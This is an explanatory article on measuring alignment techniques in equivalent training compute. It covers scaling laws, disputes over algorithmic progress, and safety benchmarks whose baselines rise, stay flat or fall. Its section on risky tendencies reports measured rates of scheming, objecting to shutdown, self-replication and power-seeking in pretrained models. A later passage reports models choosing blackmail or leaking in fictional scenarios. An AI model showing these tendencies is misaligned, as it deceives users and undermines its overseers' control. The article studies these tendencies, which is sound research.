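# Measuring the gains of alignment techniques in equivalent training compute

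## What it means to state a safety gain in training compute

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. For example, a developer might train a model on people's judgements of its answers, or remove material about weapons from its training data. Researchers usually report the benefit as a change in a test score. They can also report how much more training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. If a model with the technique scores as well as one without it that had 5 times the training compute, the technique has a *compute multiplier* of 5.

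The unit comes from research on algorithmic progress, in which researchers try to separate what better methods contribute to AI from what bigger computers contribute. Their estimates still differ by a factor of ten or more, and several of the reasons also apply to safety.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts with *pretraining*: the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, in word fragments known as tokens, and nudges the parameters so that the network predicts each next token better. The *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a network with N parameters that reads D tokens, the standard approximation is

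C ≈ 6ND

so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens costs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and researchers call the formula for that curve a scaling law. A widely used version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

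E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors that come from a network of limited size and a limited supply of text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a compute scaling exponent of 0.093 for small modern models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At that exponent, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. A technique that changes a score only modestly can therefore have a very large compute multiplier if the score changes slowly with compute.

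With a fixed budget, training a bigger network also means training it on less text. *Compute-optimal training* means dividing the budget between size and text so that the loss is as low as possible. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into size. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this to equal growth in size and text, known as the "Chinchilla" rule. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that this correction alone cuts the compute large models need to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4. Anyone who tests a technique against a baseline with a badly divided budget will wrongly credit the technique with savings of this kind.

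### Progress as saved compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed score, because scores are hard to compare. Machine-learning papers report accuracy, game points, Elo ratings and many other measures, and equal gains on one measure can represent unequal progress. For example, going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and counted the operations used. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, while better chips gave an 11-fold gain over the same years.

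The figure of 44 is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have lowered the figure to 30. For the later networks, a small change to how the learning rate decayed often shifted the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and methods became 25 times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in *effective compute*, the compute that someone with 2012 methods would have needed for the same results.

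For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered published results for 231 models, without retraining any, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times. They acknowledged that their data don't directly show a gain even half that size.

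### The current estimates and the dispute over them

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models on one capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. It estimates the slope of capability against compute within families of models that share a training recipe, and attributes improvement beyond that slope to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the slope, which the paper estimates from three families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The LLaMA 2 slope implies a 4x fall each year, and the flatter LLaMA 3.1 slope implies 20x.

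Other estimates are higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) tracked the least training compute used so far to reach each level of capability. His estimates of yearly progress have a weighted average of 60x across levels and a median of 16x. Anson Ho reviewed the field in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and estimated about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

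Gundlach and colleagues doubt that a single yearly rate means much. They removed well-known innovations from small models and found that the whole set they tested reduced compute less than tenfold. The large savings appear only at large scale. In their experiments, loss falls faster with added compute for the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, than for its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. Two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the analysis gave a total of 6,930-fold, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still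 quotes. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so both totals rest on a very long extrapolation.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains "mixture of experts" Transformers, a newer design, on ever larger budgets. The multiplier of these models grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, so a multiplier is nearly meaningless without a named baseline and scale.

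Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point about scale but expects the distortion to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the gain is about 3. If the company instead uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5.

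What counts as a method also matters, because gains credited to algorithms may come from better data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of them do, and Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by pairing each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and switching recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times. They found a joint improvement of 1.57x a year, well below the usual estimates, but they suspect that some gains appear only in larger models than theirs.

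Their joint figure of 1.57x a year compounds to about 15x over six years, whereas their separate figures of 12.0x and 3.7x multiply to 44x. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that their innovations together delivered 7.9x, although the product of the separate multipliers is 21.7x. A developer who combines several alignment techniques should likewise not expect the total gain to equal the product of the separate gains.

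All of these estimates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Nobody can yet convert this acceleration into a new multiplier, because losses by date alone don't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

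### From a whole field to a single technique

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to single techniques used after pretraining, such as giving a model a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. For each technique, they estimated the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to raise the score by as much. They called this multiplier the *compute-equivalent gain*. It was above 5 for most of the techniques and above 20 for some, though the additional training typically used less than 1% of the original compute.

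The survey includes no new experiments, and many of its figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools are equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute on those tests. They are not necessarily equivalent to that much compute overall, because they help with fewer tasks than extra compute, which improves a model at nearly everything. One entry in the survey, InstructGPT, is an alignment technique that uses human preferences to train a model to follow instructions.

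An earlier version of this idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and there is generally no smooth loss to plot. In the video game StarPilot, an agent must learn to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10 points, but it needs little more skill to score 15 or 20, so equal gains in score can reflect very different gains in ability. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) avoids this problem by defining an agent's *intrinsic performance* as the minimum compute needed to reach the same score with a model of any size from a given family.

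Stating a safety gain as a compute multiplier leaves out how often the model still fails the safety test. A technique can be worth 5 times the training compute and still leave a model that fails most of the time. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out a similar limitation of intrinsic performance, which cannot be used to predict how well an agent will play with more compute because it equals compute by definition.

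### Why use the unit for safety

Safety scores are hard to compare, the same problem that Hernandez and Brown complained of. One group reports the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, another reports a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology, and it isn't obvious whether a ten-point gain on the first matters more than a ten-point gain on the second. Stating both gains as multiples of training compute puts them on one scale.

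A safety gain stated in training compute, unlike a change in a refusal rate, can be converted into years of AI growth. Training compute for frontier language models has risen 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If models get safer with compute even without the alignment technique, a multiplier of 5 puts a model trained with it one year of compute growth ahead of those trained without it. Better training methods shorten that lead. If they triple the value of each FLOP every year, and help on the safety test as much as they do elsewhere, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lead shrinks to about seven months.

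The *alignment tax*, meaning the extra resources needed to align a model or the capability lost by aligning it, can also be measured in training compute. A developer who knows both the tax and the safety gain in compute can compare them.

The borrowed method needs a new score, though. Gundlach and colleagues mention constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles, among the methods that make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Such a technique would seem to achieve nothing if judged by pretraining loss, so its multiplier has to come from a *baseline curve* for safety, the measured relation between training compute and a safety score in models without the technique.

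No general index of alignment progress in units of compute seems to be in wide use. Existing figures are scattered across work on human feedback, data filtering, robustness and interpretability, under different names. Some researchers use the term compute-equivalent gain and others compute ratio. For techniques meant to make a model worse at something dangerous, the term is *compute slowdown*, the factor by which an untreated model's training compute would have to be reduced to make it equally bad at the same task.

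## Choosing a safety measure that responds to compute

A safety gain from an alignment technique has a meaningful compute multiplier only if models trained without the technique get safer on the chosen test as their training compute grows. On many safety tests they don't, and on some they get less safe.

### Rising, flat and falling baselines

Suppose that untreated models gain b points on a safety test with every tenfold increase in compute, and that a technique adds Δ points to a model of some fixed size. The multiplier is then

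M = 10^(Δ/b)

If a technique adds 10 points and untreated models gain 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier is 100. If untreated models gain only 1 point, the same 10-point improvement gives a multiplier of 10 billion. The multiplier goes to infinity as the slope b approaches zero, so a huge multiplier may only be evidence of a flat baseline. Davidson and colleagues warned about their own figures that a high compute-equivalent gain can mean that extra compute barely improves scores on that test, and that the figure stops being meaningful once the baseline is flat.

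A shallow slope is nearly as troublesome as a flat one, because researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of models. Suppose b is estimated at 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 3.5. A 10-point gain then has a multiplier of 100,000, with a range of about 700 to 10²⁰. If the range for b includes zero, the multiplier has no upper limit.

When untreated models get worse with compute, b is negative and no increase in compute matches the technique. The formula still gives a multiplier. With b at −5, the multiplier for the 10-point gain is 0.01, because the untreated model with the same score has a hundredth of the compute. This number is of little use for most safety properties, since developers are unlikely to shrink a model that far just to stop it flattering users. The exception is when the technique is meant to remove a dangerous ability.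 A smaller model does lack the ability, and the compute slowdown expresses the technique's effect as this kind of reduction in compute.

### TruthfulQA, a measure that changed direction

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presented a test on which larger models did worse. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Language models learn to predict human text, so a better predictor should be better at reproducing common human mistakes. The results fitted this expectation. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tested, with 350 million parameters, gave true answers to 37.0% of the questions, compared with 20.4% for the largest, with 175 billion. On the mirror question, the large model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the small one made a true but unhelpful remark about glass reflecting light.

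The scoring rule accounts for part of the fall. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so evasive and irrelevant answers passed, and small models gave many of them. If the same answers must also be informative to count, the baseline is nearly flat, at 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3, 19.3% for the two middle sizes and 18.2% for the largest.

The choice of questions explains some more of the trend. Lin and colleagues tested their first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 model and threw away those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The average truth score on the untested questions fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest, a smaller drop than on the whole set, where it fell from 0.330 to 0.209. But the selection of questions doesn't explain all of the trend. GPT-Neo/J, a separate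 family of models that wasn't used to select questions, also got less truthful with size. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

Newer models reversed the trend. In a later appendix, Lin and colleagues report results for Anthropic's model, DeepMind's Gopher and InstructGPT on a multiple-choice version of the test. Among the largest versions of each model, scores improved with size, but very slowly. A straight-line extrapolation gave a score of only 48% for an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, more than 500 million times the size of the largest GPT-3, compared with 95% for a human. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice, and with only three data points per model, the extrapolation was little more than a guess. The reversal was clear by 2024, when *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart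 and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between TruthfulQA scores and training compute across chat models.

Size alone didn't cause the reversal. Anthropic's model improved with size only after it had been trained to behave as if prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that step, it got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. Gopher didn't have that training, but DeepMind had filtered its pretraining text more heavily towards high-quality and scientific sources. The slope of a baseline curve therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the test, so a multiplier calculated for one generation of models may not exist for the next.

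This history undercuts two of the largest figures in Davidson and colleagues' survey. They credit WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can search the web, with a gain of more than 220 on TruthfulQA, because adding it to a model with 760 million parameters helped more than moving to the 175-billion model. The 220 is the ratio of the two models' compute. But moving to the larger model didn't help on this test, so almost any improvement would have produced the same figure. InstructGPT gets a gain of more than 130 because its 1.3-billion version outscored the largest GPT-3. In Lin and colleagues' results, the plain 1.3-billion GPT-3 also outscores the largest one, with 31.9% true answers against 20.4%, so the same reasoning would give a gain of more than 130 with no technique applied. Both techniques may well make models more truthful, but these figures don't measure by how much.

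### How risky tendencies change during pretraining

TruthfulQA tests knowledge as well as honesty. Many people who worry about advanced AI are more concerned with tendencies, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how such tendencies change with pretraining compute. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget they varied the split between model size and amount of training text and used the best one, so their curves describe compute-optimal training.

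They were mainly interested in whether scale closes the gap between two kinds of test material. If error on each kind falls as a power of compute F, so that E(F) = αF^(−β), the ratio of the two errors is also a power of compute:

G(F) = E_treatment(F) / E_baseline(F) = γF^Δβ

"Baseline" means the reference material and "treatment" the material under study. The constant γ is the ratio of the two α's and sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's scaling exponent minus the treatment's. If Δβ is negative, the treatment error falls faster and the gap narrows. If Δβ is positive, the gap widens, and if it is zero, the gap stays the same. If Δβ is 0.01, each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio of treatment error to baseline error by about 2.3%. Held and colleagues interpret the direction of the change only when it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

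The results for varieties of English show why it matters whether a safety measure tracks error or the gap in error between varieties. Error fell with compute on every variety, but the gap between Nigerian and American English widened by 0.3 to 0.8% per tenfold increase, while the gap for Canadian English narrowed. A technique that makes models better at Nigerian English therefore has a finite multiplier if the measure is error on Nigerian text, but none if the measure is the gap, because more compute widens the gap.

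To measure risky tendencies, Held and colleagues used Anthropic's set of model-written questions and grouped 28 of the behaviours it covers into five clusters. As compute grew, models became more likely to give the risky answer on self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. The trend was flat or slightly downward for scheming (for instance, being willing to deceive a user to help them) and incorrigibility (for instance, objecting to shutdown). Depending on the text collection, the likelihood of a risky answer changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute for scheming, and by between −0.39 and −0.03 for incorrigibility.

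Slopes this small produce absurdly large multipliers. A technique that lowers the incorrigibility likelihood by 2 percentage points would have a multiplier of about 130,000 with the steepest of the three slopes (−0.39), about 8 million with −0.29, and around 10⁶⁷ with −0.03. For the three clusters that rise with compute, a technique that reduces them cannot have a multiplier above 1, because more compute moves an untreated model further from the treated model's score. None of the five clusters would therefore be a good basis for a compute equivalent, even though several describe the behaviour that an alignment technique is supposed to prevent.

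The likelihoods also measure less than the names of the clusters suggest. Each one is the average probability that a model assigns to the answer that matches the risky behaviour. The models had only been pretrained, without instruction training or a settled character as an assistant, and a higher probability may partly reflect a better understanding of the question. The test doesn't require a model to act, or to be able to do what the answer describes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Some of the "risks" are also mild. The self-improvement cluster, for example, includes a wish to be deployed in the real world. The study's largest compute budget was about a millionth of that of today's largest training runs, so the flat line for scheming is weak evidence about frontier models.

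### Safety tests that track capability

Choosing safety tests on which compute helps a lot would avoid flat baselines, but Ren and colleagues give a reason to distrust those tests too. They asked which benchmarks make it easy to present an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety, a practice they call "safetywashing."

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score. They put the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did the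 same with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
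| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing less preference for stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated text that triggers harmful answers | −0.28 | −0.09 |
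| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The top four rows of the table are candidates for a multiplier, the next three (which include a test of robustness to adversarial inputs) look too flat, and scores on the last two fall with compute. But a correlation between rankings is only a hint, because it doesn't show how much scores change with compute. Scores could rank models perfectly by compute and still barely differ, which would make any multiplier enormous. The models also came from many developers with different approaches to safety training, whereas a baseline curve needs models that differ in compute and little else.

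Two ways of scoring one property can land at opposite ends of such a table. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while a purer measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had one of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two terms together:

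Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term is about calibration. The second shrinks as a model that is right more than half the time gets more accurate.

A made-up example shows how this affects a compute multiplier. A model is right 70% of the time but its confidence is always 90%, so its Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A calibration technique lowers its confidence to 70%, and the score drops to 0.21. A larger untreated model that is right 78% of the time with 98% confidence also scores about 0.21. Measured by Brier score, the technique is worth the difference in compute between the two models, even though the treated model is perfectly calibrated and the larger one is as overconfident as the smaller one was before treatment. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model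 but object to using it across models. A compute multiplier needs both comparisons, so their objection applies to it.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds to these doubts with results from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that models correctly judged safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models on the benchmark's official score. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, the more knowledgeable models were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking, with a correlation of −0.44.

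Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable small samples are. The figure of 0.16 comes from 20 models, but it was 0.85 on their first nine. An apparent trade-off between two of their safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18 models. Anyone who classifies a measure as rising or flat from four or five models in one family should expect shifts this large, although models within a family have more in common.

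Combining many benchmarks into a general safety score, as capability researchers have done for capability, may not avoid the problem, because the evidence for a single underlying quantity is poor. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare benchmarks that don't track capability. Many of them were only very weakly correlated with each other, apart from three that all test resistance to "jailbreaks",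 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A multiplier measured on one benchmark therefore gives little reason to expect a similar figure on another benchmark for the same concept.

### A dilemma, and the best reply to it

Together, these findings challenge the idea of a compute equivalent for safety. If scores on a safety test rise sharply with compute, a sceptic can argue that the test measures capability under another name. Ren and colleagues call this the jangle fallacy, the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names. No multiplier can be calculated for a test on which compute doesn't improve scores. If the sceptic is right, the method works only on tests that have little to do with safety.

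The best reply is that a property can depend on capability and still matter for safety. TruthfulQA includes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. A person who believed that could die, whether the model lacked the right information or was repeating a popular myth. If larger models make this mistake less often, they are safer in that respect, and it doesn't matter that they are also better at mathematics.

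Ren and colleagues come close to granting this, since they allow that a benchmark may capture a desirable safety property and also track capability. They conclude that because bigger models will probably acquire the property anyway, researchers should work on problems that scale won't fix. Applying that advice requires knowing how long scale would take, which a multiplier measures. If compute grows 5x a year, a gain with a multiplier of 10,000 would take nearly six years to arrive without the technique, and many people could be harmed in that time.

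The reply works only if the technique and the extra compute improve the same thing. In the calibration example they don't, so the multiplier is misleading even if calibration matters a lot. A technique may also raise a safety score just by making the model more capable. Researchers then have to adjust the multiplier for capability before crediting it to alignment.

More compute doesn't necessarily make a model safer overall. It reduces misconceptions, but it also adds knowledge relevant to weapons, as the last row of the table shows, and it may erode other things that developers rely on, such as reasoning that people can read. A test's correlation with capability, whether high or low, can't settle whether the test matters. Ren and colleagues themselves point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210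 benchmarks, argues that the field overlooks the methods that safety engineers have long used to model and measure risk.

The dilemma therefore applies to only some safety measures. On the evidence so far, it rules out compute equivalents for tendencies such as scheming, but they may still work where models fail partly through ignorance or incompetence, as with truthfulness and moral knowledge. These areas are a substantial part of safety, though probably not the part that worries alignment researchers most.

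### What to report when there is no multiplier

The simplest option is to report the scores with and without the technique at every model size tested, along with the slope of the untreated models' scores and its uncertainty. A reader can then see that the baseline is flat. Researchers can also report, for example, that no untreated model up to 10²⁴ FLOP scored as well as the treated one. That statement is true whether the baseline rises or falls, and it is harder to misread than "more than 220 times the compute".

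Held and colleagues' relative law offers something closer to a single figure. They mostly used it to compare test materials, but in an appendix they compared training methods on the same material, taking one method's error as the baseline. For an alignment technique, G(F) would be the failure rate of treated models divided by that of untreated ones. If the technique halves failures at 10¹⁸ FLOP and Δβ is 0.05, the ratio at 10²⁰ FLOP is 0.5 × 100^0.05, or about 0.63, so the technique removes 37% of failures instead of half. The calculation doesn't require finding how much compute would match the technique, so the ratio remains usable when untreated models don't improve, provided both failure rates follow a reasonably steady trend. In Held and colleagues' own comparison, the training algorithm Muon's clear lead over its rivals at small scale shrank as compute grew.

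A technique can also reverse the trend, as Anthropic's did on TruthfulQA. Its untreated models got worse with size while its treated models got better, so no multiplier above 1 exists. This is arguably a better result than a large multiplier on a rising baseline. Ren and colleagues recommend judging new techniques partly by how far they make safety improve with scale. The figures to report are then the slopes with and without the technique.

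Both the ratio and the slopes require treated models at several sizes. Producing them takes a lot of compute if the technique changes pretraining, but much less if developers apply it afterwards, because they can start from existing models. Held and colleagues have released all 255 of their models.

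## Building the baseline curve and calculating the multiplier

If untreated models get safer on a test as their training compute grows, a researcher can calculate a technique's compute multiplier in six steps:

1. Train untreated models with several different compute budgets.
2. Keep the training data, the tuning and the test the same throughout, so that the models differ only in compute.
3. Draw the baseline curve through their scores.
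4. Apply the technique to a model with one of those budgets, and score it.
5. Find the compute at which the baseline curve reaches the treated model's score.
6. Divide that compute by the treated model's own.

Most of the work, and most of the error, is in the first three steps.

### Training the untreated models

Each point on the curve should show the best score that an untreated model can reach with that much compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, and they fitted a parabola to the results to find that minimum. This method requires many models. Held and colleagues trained 85 on each text collection to get a curve with seven points, one for each budget.

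The models must also be equally well tuned. One of the most important training settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and the best rate changes with model size. In *Chimera* (2026), a study of image-generating models, a rate tuned at one size was wrong for most other sizes. The scaling law fitted to the results then favoured models that were too large and trained too little. Held and colleagues couldn't run a full search at every size, so they took one well-tuned configuration and used formulas to adjust its settings to each model's width and budget.

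The format of the test also affects the curve. When Held and colleagues used the standard multiple-choice format for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, compute explained only 28% of the variation in the models' loss. It explained 61% when they measured the probability of the whole answer instead of just its letter. The best accuracy hardly changed (81.3% compared with 82.0%). Many safety tests are multiple-choice, so the format may cause some of the noise in their baseline curves.

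Researchers can fit a formula to the measured points or join them with lines. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares training algorithms, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and extends the end lines beyond the measured range. This avoids assuming a formula, but the lines should be straight on a logarithmic compute axis. Suppose the scaling exponent is 0.1, so the baseline's reducible loss falls from 1 at some budget to 0.794 at ten times that budget. If a treated model with the smaller budget has a reducible loss of 0.9, the true multiplier is 2.9. Joining the two baseline points with a straight line gives 3.1 on a logarithmic axis and 5.4 on an ordinary one.

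### The formula for a power law

With compute-optimal training, loss usually follows a power law in compute:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. The same formula can describe the failure rate on a safety test, where E is the failure rate that would remain however much compute was used, perhaps because some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct.

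Let L0 be the loss of an untreated model with compute C, and L1 the loss of a treated model with the same compute. C′ is the compute at which an untreated model would match the treated one. Then

L0 − E = A·C^(−α)

L1 − E = A·C′^(−α)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes A and leaves (C′/C)^α on the right. The multiplier is therefore

m = C′/C = ((L0 − E)/(L1 − E))^(1/α)

Suppose untreated models fail a safety test 60% of the time at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 50% at 10¹⁹, 41.5% at 10²⁰ and 35% at 10²¹. These results fit a curve with E = 10% and α = 0.1. A treated model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP fails 36% of the time. The reducible failure rates are 31.5% without the technique and 26% with it, so the multiplier is (31.5/26)^10, or about 7. An untreated model would need about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to do as well, which is within the range tested.

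The power of 1/α makes the multiplier very sensitive to α. If a technique removes 10% of the reducible loss, its multiplier is about 2.9 when α is 0.1 and about 8.2 when α is 0.05. The power also magnifies errors in the scores. If α is 0.05 and the measured reduction is 10%, the true multiplier is about 5.3 if the technique actually removes 8% and about 12.9 if it removes 12%.

E is hard to estimate because no model reaches it. Within the tested range, its value has little effect on the multiplier. If the researcher in the example assumes that E is zero, the best-fitting α drops to about 0.08, but the multiplier is still between 6 and 7 because the new curve passes close to the same four points. Beyond the tested range, the two curves diverge. If the treated model failed only 15% of the time, the multiplier would be about 100 million with E at 10% and about 500,000 with E at zero. If it failed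 less than 10% of the time, the curve with E at 10% would give no multiplier.

For a technique meant to make a model worse at something, L1 is higher than L0 and m is below 1. The compute slowdown is then 1/m. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a slowdown of more than 7,000×.

### Straight lines on benchmark scores

Researchers often have too few untreated models to fit a power law. A common shortcut is to assume that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is the assumption behind the earlier formula M = 10^(Δ/b).

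Davidson and colleagues used this shortcut for process supervision. In the experiment they drew on, a model wrote many solutions to each maths problem and a second model, the verifier, chose one to submit. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learned from whether the final answers were correct. Under process supervision, it learned from people's judgements of each step in the reasoning, and the score was about 8 percentage points higher. For comparison, a model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72% under outcome supervision, compared with 52% for the smaller model. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 8 points takes 8/20 of the increase in compute that a gain of 20 points takes:

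m = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

An 8-point gain gives a score between those of the two models, so the estimate doesn't extrapolate. But a line through two points always fits perfectly, so the data can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. The scores are also approximate. The multiplier would be 6.4 if the true gain were 7 points and 10.8 if it were 9.

Davidson and colleagues' figures for Minerva show what happens when the line has to reach much further. Minerva is a version of Google's language model PaLM with extra training on carefully cleaned maths and science papers. It can also use majority voting, which means writing many solutions and submitting the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to PaLM's scores on four benchmarks and got these multipliers:

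| Benchmark | Cleaned data | Cleaned data and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

The largest PaLM has about 67 times as much training compute as the smallest. A multiplier of 1,200,000 therefore requires extending the line at least four powers of ten beyond the largest model. Accuracy is unlikely to stay on a straight line that far, because it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%. MATH was one of the hardest of the four benchmarks, so PaLM's scores were probably near the flat bottom of the S. A line fitted to that part rises too slowly, which exaggerates the compute needed to match Minerva. Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures "implausibly high" and suspected that the straight-line fit was the cause.

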